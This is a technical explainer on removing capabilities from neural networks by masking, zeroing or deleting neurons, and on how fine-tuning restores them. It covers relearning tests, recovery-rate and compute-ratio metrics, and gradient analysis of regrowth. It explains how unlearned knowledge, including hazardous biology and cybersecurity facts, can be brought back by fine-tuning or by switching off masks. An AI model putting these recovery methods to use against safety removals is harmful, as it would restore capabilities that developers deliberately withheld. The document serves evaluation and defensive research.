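# Zeroed and deleted parameters: how fast removed capabilities return under further training

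## Masking, zeroing and deleting the parameters behind a capability

Capability removal means making a trained neural network unable to do some kind of task, such as writing code, while leaving its other abilities mostly intact. Researchers measure a capability by the model's accuracy on examples of the task, or by its loss, a score of how wrong its outputs are. Some removal methods find the parameters that the capability depends on and mask, zero or excise them. Masking keeps the parameters' values in storage but multiplies them by zero whenever the model runs. Zeroing overwrites the values with zero but leaves the parameters in place as trainable entries. Excising removes the parameters from the architecture, which makes the weight matrices smaller. The three resulting models can give the same outputs and still respond differently to further training.

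### Weights, neurons and training

A neural network transforms numbers through many multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and most of them are weights, each of which sets how strongly one value affects another. Nearly all large language models use the transformer architecture, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes block by block. A transformer represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. Attention heads add information from other tokens. Each head computes how much each earlier position matters for the current one, then adds a transformed mix of the vectors from those positions.

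The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. It consists of neurons, often thousands of them, and each neuron does two things. It multiplies the incoming vector by its read-in weights and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, which gives a single number, the activation. Then it multiplies its write-out weights by that activation and adds the result to the layer's output. Written out for an input $x$, with $g$ as the non-linear function and $u$ running over the neurons:

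$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_u g(x\cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\,w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Each neuron's contribution is a separate term in a sum, so an engineer can take one term out without touching the others.

During training, backpropagation works backwards from the output to compute the gradient, which gives how fast and in which direction the loss changes as each weight changes. An optimiser then shifts each weight slightly to lower the loss. *Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (2025) describes Adam, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Fine-tuning continues this process on a model that has already been through its main training, usually with far fewer examples.

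Pruning means removing parameters from a network, normally to reduce the storage and computation it needs. Unstructured pruning removes scattered single weights, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. For unlearning, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, split the training data into a forget set, whose influence should go, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. They define success as a model that behaves as if it had trained on the retain set alone. The standard for true absence is therefore a reference model, meaning a comparable model that never saw the forget data. Training one from scratch is too expensive for large language models, so most studies use proxies. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, use the word unlearning more loosely, for removing ability on a dataset that exemplifies a skill,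 and this is the sense that fits capabilities.

### One neuron, removed three ways

Take a feed-forward layer with three neurons, A, B and C, which receives two numbers and puts out two numbers. The non-linear function is the common one that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that C carries the unwanted capability. For the input (2, 1) the layer works like this:

| Neuron | Read-in weights | Write-out weights | Activation | Adds to the output |
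|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| B | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | 1 | (0, 2) |
| C | (−1, 4) | (3, 1) | 2 | (6, 2) |

The intact layer puts out the sum, (9, 4). Now remove C.

With C masked, the numbers −1, 4, 3 and 1 are still in the file, but the program multiplies each by zero before use. C's activation is 0, so C adds (0, 0) and the output is (3, 2). With C zeroed, the file has four zeros where those numbers were, and the output is again (3, 2). Excising C removes its column from the read-in matrix, which goes from 2×3 to 2×2, and its row from the write-out matrix, which goes from 3×2 to 2×2. The output is then (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2).

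The three edited layers give the same output for every input, because C's term in the sum is always zero. For (1, 3), the activations are 4, 0 and 11, and the intact layer outputs (37, 11), while all three edited layers output (4, 0). Apart from rounding error, it is impossible to distinguish the three just by running the model. In *Soft Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, He, Kang and colleagues (2018) rely on the same fact in image networks, where filters play the part of neurons. Once a filter is all zeros, they remove it and rebuild the layer at a smaller size, which doesn't change the output.

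The differences are all in the file and in what training can do with it.

| | C masked | C zeroed | C excised |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the file stores | 12 weights, C's old values among them, and 12 mask entries | 12 weights, four of them zero | 8 weights |
| What can receive a gradient | A and B; C's weights get none while the mask is on | A and B, and C's four entries, depending on which of the surrounding weights are zero | A and B |
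| What someone holding the file can change | Switch off the mask and have C back exactly, with no training | Train C's entries or type new numbers into them | Train A and B, or build in a new neuron that starts without C's values |

Masking can therefore be undone using what is saved with the model, though the standard tool makes this easy to overlook. Paganini's *Pruning Tutorial* uses the pruning functions of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to prune 30% of the connections in one layer of a small image network. The saved model contains both the mask and the complete unpruned weights, stored in a tensor named `weight_orig`. A separate command, `torch.nn.utils.prune.remove`, discards the mask and the original values and stores the pruned weights as an ordinary parameter. The tutorial describes this as making the pruning permanent, but in the terms used here it turns masked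 weights into zeroed ones, which an optimiser can update.

One user, Uzair, found this out by accident. In *When do we call the prune.remove() function when using the pruning toolbox*, a PyTorch forum post, he describes pruning 70% of the filters in each layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. When he made the pruning "permanent" and then fine-tuned, the network performed almost as well as the unpruned one. When he fine-tuned with the masks still on, performance dropped significantly. The obvious explanation is that the zeroed weights were trainable in the first case and became nonzero again, but he doesn't report checking this, and the post is a single anecdote without performance figures.

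The terms for removal in published papers are no more reliable than the library's. Pochinkov and Schoots "delete" a neuron by setting its read-in weights, write-out weights and bias (a constant added to the sum before the non-linear function) to 0.0, which is zeroing. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, "prune" neurons by setting their weights to zero through a binary mask. According to *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), retraining generally keeps a fixed mask, so that masked weights take no part in it, but a mask entry for every weight becomes unwieldy in a large language model, and engineers commonly write the zeros directly into the weights. To tell whether a removal could reverse itself, a reader therefore has to check which operation was used.

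Excising a whole neuron, which *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) gives as a basic case of structured pruning, removes a row or column from each matrix and leaves ordinary dense matrices. Scattered single weights can't be excised this way, because a matrix that loses one entry is no longer rectangular. Recent transformers also have more to remove per neuron than the toy layer does, since many use a gated feed-forward layer with two read-in matrices (the gate and up projections) and one write-out matrix (the down projection). Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, excise a neuron by slicing its row from both read-in matrices and its column from the write-out matrix. For an attention head, *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the block of the output projection together with the matching parts of the query,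 key and value matrices. Cutting only the output block silences the head just as effectively, but leaves its query, key and value weights in the file.

### Regrowth in place and takeover

Further training can restore a removed capability in two ways. It can make the zeroed parameters useful again (regrowth in place), or it can adjust the surviving parameters to do what the removed ones did (takeover).

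He and colleagues deliberately let pruned filters regrow. After every pass through the training data, they set the filters with the smallest weights to zero, then train for another pass with those filters still open to updates, and backpropagation makes them non-zero again. They remove the zero filters only at the end. They contrast this with "hard" pruning, in which a filter never changes again after it is cut, and argue that the soft version keeps the original network's full capacity available during training. That capacity is an advantage for their purpose, but in a model that is supposed to have lost a capability, it leaves room for the capability to return.

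Excision closes this route, since there is no entry left to update, but it does not prevent takeover, as the toy layer shows. With C gone, the output for (2, 1) is (3, 2), where the intact layer gave (9, 4). If A's write-out weights change from (1, 0) to (3, ⅔), A adds (9, 2), B still adds (0, 2), and the output is (9, 4) again. The repair does not carry over to the input (1, 3), for which the altered layer outputs about (12, 2.7) instead of the original (37, 11). Takeover has to fit the lost function into neurons that compute different functions and are already used for other things, and with few neurons it may only ever be partial.

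Siam and colleagues deleted about 35% of the feed-forward neurons from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code-writing model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 85.4% to 43.3%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 68.3%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 62.8% to 6.7% and recovered to 31.1%. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small correction to each surviving matrix. The deleted rows and columns therefore could not regrow, and all of the recovery came from the surviving parts of the network taking over.

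It is less clear how far that applies to removing a capability. The removed neurons were the ones *least* specific to coding, because the aim was to shrink the model while keeping it good at coding. In a separate run, the researchers removed the most task-specific neurons instead, and accuracy collapsed completely once around 10% were gone. Removing a capability would be much more like this separate run, but the recovery figures come from the first one.

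Lo and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to pick out names in text, then zeroed the half of its neurons most strongly associated with place names. Its F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) on names of all kinds fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining, or two passes through the data, brought it back to 0.915. They found that earlier layers and neurons that had already responded to similar words had taken over the concept.

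### Who faces the question

Developers who release open weights, which anyone can download and train, have the least control over what happens to the model afterwards. Masking hardly removes a capability from such a release, because any recipient can switch the mask off. Zeroing or deleting the parameters destroys their old values in the released copy, so the remaining concern is how much training a recipient would need to restore the capability.

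Other developers never release the weights but keep training the model themselves after the removal, for instance to add a new skill. The capability can then return without anyone intending it. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) describes unlearned knowledge re-emerging in language models after fine-tuning on a small set of examples, even seemingly unrelated ones. A routine update could partly undo a removal that had looked complete, and the team would notice only if it tested for the capability again.

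A developer or regulator may ask someone to certify that a capability has been removed, whether for safety or under privacy rules such as the EU's right to be forgotten. Certifiers who can only query the model cannot distinguish a mask from an excision, and they learn little about what further training would bring back. They need the model file and a relearning test, which means fine-tuning the model after removal to see how much of the capability returns and how fast. Xu and colleagues applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, an open language model that had scored 78.9% on the forget set. All six lowered the score, but after a single round of fine-tuning on the forget set, it returned to about 77% for at least two of the methods. A low score is therefore not sufficient evidence of removal. These methods adjust weights by further training and delete nothing, so the result doesn't show whether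 a capability would return as easily after excision.

Much of what researchers know about how networks recover after losing parameters comes from pruning, where quick recovery is the goal. In *PERP*, Zimmer, Andoni and colleagues (2023) removed the smallest weights from several language models. The performance of OPT-2.7B, a model from Meta, collapsed even at moderate levels of pruning. Retraining only the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale values between blocks and make up 0.01% of the total, then recovered most of the lost performance within 1,000 steps. The pruned weights stayed at zero throughout, so this was again takeover by the remaining parameters. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that a badly damaged network probably keeps most of its useful features. This suggests that a deliberately removed capability may also return quickly, but the evidence is limited because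 pruning small weights throughout a network doesn't target any particular capability.

Pochinkov and Schoots targeted specific neurons. They scored each neuron by how active it was on the forget set relative to the retain set, and zeroed the top scorers 2% at a time. In the largest OPT model they tried, with 6.7 billion parameters, they could cut accuracy on code by around 80% while losing about 20% on general text. They suspect that methods like theirs are more likely to remove a behaviour than to hide it. They name a measurement that would check this, the anamnesis index, which assesses how much retraining a model needs to regain its original performance on the forget set. They did not run it because retraining large language models is expensive.

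## Measuring how fast a removed capability returns

Relearning tests are hard to interpret because fine-tuning can both restore a capability that the removal had only hidden and teach the capability from scratch. For example, training on code would improve the coding of even a model that had never seen code. A fast return is therefore evidence of incomplete removal only if the same training would have done much less for a model that never had the capability.

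### Training on some facts and testing on others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tune a model on some of the removed facts and test it on others that are independent of them. This distinguishes recovering removed facts from learning them anew. Suppose a developer has removed the dates of twentieth-century events. The tester fine-tunes the model on a few hundred of them, including the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, and then asks when Pac-Man came out. The model can't work out that date from the ones it was just taught. If it now answers such held-out questions much better than chance, the answers must already have been in its weights.

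Fine-tuning a model on some of the facts it was trained to unlearn can also bring back the rest, because unlearning tends to suppress the whole group together. Roger's 2024 blog post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, describes this fine-tuning as making the model "try" to answer.

The paper's definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the true answer been the other year. Write $\theta$ for the trained weights, $U$ for the unlearning process and $Y$ for the answer. Then the mutual information between the final weights and the answer must be zero:

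$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a stand-in. High accuracy means the information is present, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is absent, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some facts would not help recover the others.

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with three sets of facts that the model had learned in its main training: dates of events, general exam questions, and questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. RMU disturbs the activations in some layers when the input is about the forbidden topic. The last method simply trains the model on wrong answers. They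 set the strength of each so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Then they fine-tuned on 628 questions, tested on 157 others, and repeated this with a different split. Their summary figure is the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

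The recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method on all three datasets. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, further training still recovered the dates.

The results were different for a fourth set, random birthdays of made-up people, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for the other two methods, gradient difference and wrong answers. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by a short fine-tuning run are learned more shallowly and are easier to remove. If so, studies that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will overestimate how well their methods work. In an earlier version of the dataset, which accidentally gave a few duplicate names different birthdays, the "removed" birthdays had come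 back. A reviewer's question led to a corrected dataset, and most of the birthdays then no longer came back under those two methods.

Deeb and Roger also tried the test on a model that they knew still contained the information. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Fine-tuning quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back up to 83%.

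All this works for facts, but Deeb and Roger say their evaluation doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, because coding is hard to divide into parts that don't help with each other. Roger is more hopeful in the blog post. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and he thinks a developer could remove that knowledge much like any other set of facts. One commenter doubts that skills will behave like arbitrary facts, since networks may store them in different kinds of circuit.

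Another commenter objects that a model might quickly relearn deleted material even if no information about it remained. Perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole that a little fine-tuning on related text could fill. Roger replies that if the hole is so easy to fill, nobody should be very confident that the information is out of reach. For independent facts, I(U(θ);Y)=0 answers the objection, because nothing left in the model can supply a stranger's year of birth. The objection is stronger for a skill, which the model might relearn with little training from what it still knows. A tester then needs a reference model to find out how much training that normally takes.

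### The procedure

With a reference model included, the test goes as follows.

1. Divide the removed material into a part for fine-tuning and a part for scoring, and check that no fact or problem appears in both. Set aside a retain set as well.
2. Train or find a reference model.
3. Fine-tune the edited model, the reference model and the original model on the same data, at several learning rates and with several budgets.
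4. Every few steps, score all three models on the held-out material and on the retain set. Plot the scores against training steps and against tokens.
5. Report the strongest recovery from any run, along with the training that produced it.

The reference model is hard to obtain because retraining a large language model is expensive. Invented facts avoid this problem, since any model that hasn't been taught them can serve as the reference. Deeb and Roger checked their invented birthdays this way. They fine-tuned a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its accuracy on the held-out ones reached at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. For material published at a known date, a model released earlier can be the reference. For a broad capability, the closest substitute is usually a pair of smaller models, one trained on all the data and one on filtered data.

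The tester reports the strongest recovery because one successful run proves that the capability can return, whereas a failed run may only mean that the learning rate was wrong. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, each double the last, for six epochs each, and kept the best result. Picking the best of 36 scores on the same questions favours lucky ones, which may explain part of the gap between 31.2% and 25%. Selecting the reference model's best score in the same way should cancel most of this bias.

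### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A developer removes a set of facts from a model, and a tester fine-tunes three models on half of those facts. Each training step uses 16 questions of about 100 tokens, or 1,600 tokens. At the best learning rate, accuracy on the held-out facts develops like this:

| Steps | Tokens | Original model | Reference model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
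| 0 | 0 | 69% | 25% | 30% |
| 50 | 80,000 | 70% | 26% | 50% |
| 100 | 160,000 | 70% | 27% | 62% |
| 400 | 640,000 | 70% | 27% | 57% |

Before fine-tuning, the edited model looks almost as ignorant as the reference model. At its best it reaches 62%, while the original model scores 70% and the reference model 27%. The recovered share is the part of the gap between reference and original that the edited model has closed:

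$$\frac{62-27}{70-27}=\frac{35}{43}\approx 81\%$$

A tester who looked only at step 400 would have calculated a recovered share of (57 − 27)/43, or about 70%. Deeb and Roger scored a total of 314 answers for each result, which gives a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Applied to the 62% alone, that margin means the recovered share could be anywhere from 69% to 94%.

The recovery rate for the same data would be 62/70, or 89%. It is higher because it counts correct guesses as recovery: an edited model that did no better than the reference model would still have a recovery rate of 27/70, or 39%. The 88% that Deeb and Roger report therefore makes the unlearning methods look somewhat worse than a recovered share would, though most of the information clearly did come back. For the same reason, their figure of under 35% for some of the birthday runs may mean almost no recovery.

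### Steps, tokens and compute

The recovered share measures how much of a capability returns, but not how fast. The simplest measure of speed is the time to relearn, which is the number of fine-tuning steps the edited model needs to reach a chosen score. In the example, the model takes 50 steps to pass 48.5%, the halfway point between the reference and the original. Tokens are a better unit than steps for comparing studies, because one step can process 16 short questions or a thousand long documents. Tokens to baseline loss is the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to bring the loss on held-out forget data back to its level in the original model. Using loss also helps because it changes smoothly, while accuracy can stay near guessing level for a long time and then jump.

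Deeb and Roger object that relearning time lacks a reliable baseline. If a capability returns after 200 steps, that number alone doesn't show whether the model had kept it. Running the same training on the reference model largely fixes this. If the edited model needs 100,000 tokens and the reference model needs 5 million, the removal left much of the capability in the model.

A difference in loss is itself hard to judge, because each further reduction costs more training than the last. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, therefore convert losses into amounts of training. They train a baseline model on all the data and measure its loss on each kind of data $D_i$ about a hundred times along the way. To these points they fit a curve giving the loss after $s$ steps:

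$$L_i(s)=A_i\,(s+s_{0,i})^{-\alpha_i}$$

Here $A_i$, $s_{0,i}$ and $\alpha_i$ are constants chosen to fit the data. The inverse of the curve, $L_i^{-1}$, turns any loss into the number of steps after which the baseline had that loss. For a model $M$ with loss $\ell(M,D_i)$, and with BL marking the baseline, the compute ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR}(M,D_i)=\frac{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M,D_i)\big)}{L_i^{-1}\big(\ell(M_{\mathrm{BL}},D_i)\big)}$$

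A hypothetical baseline whose loss after $s$ training steps is $10\,s^{-0.1}$ finishes a 10,000-step run at a loss of 3.98. A second model has a loss of 4.27, which is only 7% higher, but the baseline reached that loss at step 5,000, so the second model's compute ratio is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5.

To test a removal, Roland and colleagues fine-tune every model on the same 512 text sequences from the forget domain, about half a million tokens, take the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, and calculate the compute ratio again. One unlearning method that had looked effective lost most of its effect in this test. The ratio gives the level a model reaches on a fixed relearning budget, so it measures speed only indirectly, and the researchers warn that with a much bigger budget even a model that never saw the data would partly catch up. A model that never saw the data can also have a ratio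 above zero without any relearning. In an experiment with children's stories, a model trained without stories about deadlines had a ratio of 0.65 on them before any fine-tuning, presumably because predicting such a story mostly requires knowing ordinary English.

### Which training data brings a capability back

The choice of fine-tuning data can decide how much of a removed capability returns. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that texts on the removed topic had less of an advantage over other texts than researchers had mostly assumed. The BLUR benchmark had seemed to confirm that on-topic texts were the most effective, but it trained on each dataset for one epoch, and the datasets differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the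 peak. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score from each run, most of the advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless *Lorem ipsum* filler restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter did.

They suspected that the wording mattered more than the topic, and tested this on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. After unlearning ten of the authors, they tried to recover those authors' full names with two fine-tuning sets. One asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, phrased like the test questions. Across three unlearning methods, the second set recovered more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on the forget set), the second set restored names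 within a few steps, while the first recovered none, even though its questions contain the missing names. An answer counted only if it gave the full name exactly, so guessing can't explain the result.

Their measure of similarity between two strings is

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other, and $|s|$ is a string's length. On average, the similarly worded questions scored 0.45 against the test questions and the on-topic ones 0.23. Yoon and colleagues call this syntactic similarity, although a count of changed letters is a rough guide to syntax.

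Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the standard phrasing ("The full name of the author is ...") and affected the names less, so fine-tuning on the same phrasing restores the template and brings the name back with it. The ratio between the loss on the template's words and the loss on the names kept rising during unlearning. When they reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the ratio settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning, fine-tuning no longer brought the names back.

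Testers should include harmless data in the same form as the held-out questions. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. Relearning tended to take fewer examples when its data had the same format as the unlearning data, whether multiple-choice questions or running text. Both findings come from methods that train a model to stop giving certain answers. Deleting neurons does not involve suppressing a standard phrasing, so wording may matter less there.

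### Measuring the activations

Xu and colleagues looked for signs inside the model that a capability will return. They feed the same inputs to the model before and after unlearning, and again after relearning, and compare the activations layer by layer. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. Their PCA similarity is the cosine of the angle between the main direction before and after, so 1 means no change. PCA shift gives the position of the average activation on a plane spanned by the original model's two main directions. With $p_i$ for that position in layer $i$, and $n$ layers, the mean PCA distance is

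$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert p_i^{\text{after}}-p_i^{\text{before}}\big\rVert$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether inputs that looked alike to the layer before still look alike afterwards. For each model, $K$ is the table of inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs, after centring:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_{\text{before}}K_{\text{after}})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_{\text{before}}^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_{\text{after}}^2)}}$$

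This measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the pattern is unchanged. The last measure, Fisher information, averages $(\partial \log p(y\mid x)/\partial w)^2$ over many examples for each weight $w$, where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the correct output $y$ for the input $x$. A large value means that the output is sensitive to that weight. The activation measures still work when an engineer deletes feed-forward neurons, because the layer's output keeps its length, but the deleted weights have no Fisher information to compare.

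In their main experiment, Xu and colleagues made 100 successive removals from Yi-6B by gradient ascent and then fine-tuned the model on the forget set. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate of unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Retain accuracy after relearning |
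|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 1.8% |

Accuracy after unlearning was very low in all three cases, but the distance distinguished the two models that later recovered from the one that didn't. Relearning used the forget set itself, so some of the recovery must be new learning. Two of the scores exceed the original, and Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have improved the model's features. A simpler explanation is that the model had just trained on the test material.

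No threshold for this distance carries over from one method to another. Xu and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gradient ascent left it at a distance of 2.56 with zero accuracy, and relearning brought accuracy back to 77.2%. Negative preference optimisation moved the same model less, to a distance of 1.26, but relearning brought accuracy back to only 43.6%. I would use these measures to compare runs of a single method, but never to replace the relearning test.

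### Tests that mislead

Poor fine-tuning can make a removed capability look harder to recover than it is. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make a model resist fine-tuning. They searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than they had needed in their other tests, and reached the same accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the original model. The amount of training data matters as much. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, forget accuracy started at zero. Fine-tuning on retained data one tenth the size of the forget set raised it to 0.05%, but with ten times as much data it reached 75.9%. Testers should also vary which weights they train, since Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA recovered more of the capability, and faster, than training all the weights. Prompting alone can miss capabilities that fine-tuning recovers. On a similarly unlearned Yi-6B,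 jailbreaks, reworded questions and worked examples in the prompt all left accuracy below 0.1%, while fine-tuning restored it to 78.2%.

A damaged model can also be mistaken for a successful removal. The model in the last row of the table above never regained the capability, but it had lost nearly every other ability too. Its retain accuracy had fallen to zero, and after relearning it scored about 20% on a common-sense quiz with five options per question, which is guessing level. Checking only the forget set would miss this damage. Besides testing on the retain set, a sensible control is to teach the edited model an unrelated new task to see whether it learns at a normal pace. Xu and colleagues found a more promising case, in which a method that changes only influential weights cut forget accuracy from 78.9% to 37.8% and retain accuracy from 65.5% to 55.9%. Relearning raised forget accuracy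 only to 46.9%. They call this "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is warranted because they fine-tuned only on retained data in that test, never on the forget set.

A fine-tuning test can also overstate how much knowledge an unlearned model retains, if the training data gives away the answers. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented TOFU authors, ten for each, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that came out before TOFU and so could not have contained any information about them. Training on 100 to 500 of the questions still significantly raised its accuracy on the others, which they attributed to spurious correlations in the data. In an unlearned model, a tester would have mistaken the same rise for hidden knowledge. They propose reporting an injection budget, an estimate of how much information the test itself could have put into the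 model. They calculate that even an optimised prompt prefix of 100 tokens holds about 1,500 bits, slightly more than it would take to encode the answers that one such prefix had "recovered" on a biology test.

The scoring method can also change how much of a capability appears to return. When Feng and colleagues counted the most probable letter, A to D, as the model's answer, fine-tuning restored unlearned models to about their original accuracy on biology questions. When they instead compared the probabilities of the written-out answers, the same kind of fine-tuning recovered much less accuracy, especially in models unlearned with negative preference optimisation. They recommend reporting results in several formats, since users rarely ask a model to answer with a letter.

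Without a reference model, a tester can't detect most of these leaks or interpret a given recovery. In the invented example, the edited model reached 62% and the original scored 70%. If the reference model had reached 58% with the same fine-tuning, the recovered share would have been (62 − 58)/(70 − 58), or 33%, and most of what looked like a returning capability would have been new learning.

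## When a zeroed weight can grow back

A relearning test shows how much of a capability returns, but not whether the zeroed weights themselves grew back. Under plain gradient descent, that depends more on which weights are zero than on how many, and an engineer can determine it before training by working out which zeroed weights receive a gradient.

### The gradients of one neuron

Call a neuron's read-in weights $u$, its bias $b$ and its write-out weights $v$. With $f$ as the non-linear function, the neuron adds $v\,f(z)$ to the layer's output, where $z=u\cdot x+b$ for an input $x$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to that output. The chain rule gives

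$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=f(z)\,\delta,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=(v\cdot\delta)\,f'(z)\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=(v\cdot\delta)\,f'(z)$$

A weight of zero can still have a non-zero gradient. The gradient for the write-out weights $v$ doesn't contain $v$, and the gradient for the read-in weights $u$ depends on $u$ only through $z$. The write-out weights can move whenever the neuron is active, and the read-in weights can move whenever the write-out weights are non-zero and the slope of $f$ at $z$ is non-zero. A weight is stuck only if some factor of its gradient is zero on every training example.

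If an engineer zeroes only $v$, the neuron stops contributing to the output. The feature detector formed by $u$ and $b$ still computes the old activation, so $v$ receives a gradient at the first training step.

In the toy layer, neuron C had the read-in weights (−1, 4) and the write-out weights (3, 1), and removing it changed the output for (2, 1) from (9, 4) to (3, 2). Suppose we set only C's write-out weights to zero, freeze everything else, and train the layer to match the intact layer's output for (2, 1), using a squared loss (with the usual factor ½) and a learning rate of 0.1. Then $\delta$ is (3, 2) − (9, 4) = (−6, −2). C's activation is still 2, so the gradient on its write-out weights is (−12, −4), and the first step changes them to (1.2, 0.4), which is 40% of the old (3, 1). Each further step closes 40% of the remaining gap, so after five steps in total the weights are 92% restored.

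The repair also works for inputs that were not in the training data. For (1, 3), the layer outputs about (34.4, 10.1), close to the original (37, 11). When neuron A took over instead, the output for that input was only about (12, 2.7). Regrowth generalises better here because the detector is already there, so training has to find only the two write-out numbers.

Engineers deliberately use this effect when they add new parts to a trained network. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built ControlNet, an add-on that makes an image generator follow a sketch or a pose. They froze the generator, copied part of it, and connected the copy through layers whose weights and biases start at zero. The add-on changes nothing at first, but the zero weights grow during training. The generator suddenly began to follow the sketches, usually within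 10,000 steps, and in one example at step 6,133.

ControlNet has one zero layer before the copy and another after it, and both can still be trained. The copy also receives the generator's ordinary input, so it outputs non-zero features. The weights after the copy therefore change at the first step, and those before it can change at the second. If the copy had output only zeros, neither layer's weights could have changed.

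*LoRA* (2021) introduced the fine-tuning method of the same name, which adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each frozen matrix. Usually one starts at random values and the other at zero, so their product is zero at first but can change as soon as training begins. If both started at zero, training would never change either.

### Zeroing the read-in side

If we zero $u$ and $b$ but leave $v$ unchanged, the activation is $f(0)$. This is 0 for the functions that most language models use, so $v$ receives no gradient. The gradient on $u$ is $(v\cdot\delta)\,f'(0)\,x$, so whether the neuron can recover depends on the slope of $f$ at zero.

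GELU and SiLU, two smooth functions common in transformers, have a slope of ½ at zero, so the read-in weights start to regrow at once. ReLU, the function in the toy layer, has a corner at zero and no single slope there. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) treat the slope as a free choice between 0 and 1 and find that 0 seems the most efficient for plain stochastic gradient descent. The common software libraries use 0. With that convention, a ReLU neuron whose read-in weights and bias are all zero can't regrow those weights, although it could if the library used a nonzero slope.

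When zeroed read-in weights grow back, training has to find the old detector again from data. In the toy layer, if C's function has slope ½ at zero, its read-in weights are set to zero and its write-out weights stay at (3, 1), then for the input (2, 1), $v\cdot\delta$ is −20 and the gradient on $u$ is (−20, −10). One step at a learning rate of 0.1 makes the read-in weights (2, 1), which point along the training input rather than along the old weights (−1, 4).

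The surviving write-out weights do speed up that search, and Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2022), in *GradMax*, make it possible to say by how much. They wanted to add neurons to a network during training without changing its output, so they gave each new neuron zero read-in weights and looked for the write-out weights that would make its gradient as large as possible. For a single neuron and $f'(0)=1$, the average gradient on $u$ is $v^{\top}M$, where

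$$M=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,x^{\top}\big]$$

Among vectors $v$ of a given length, the gradient is largest when $v$ is the top left-singular vector of $M$, the output direction in which $M$ is strongest.

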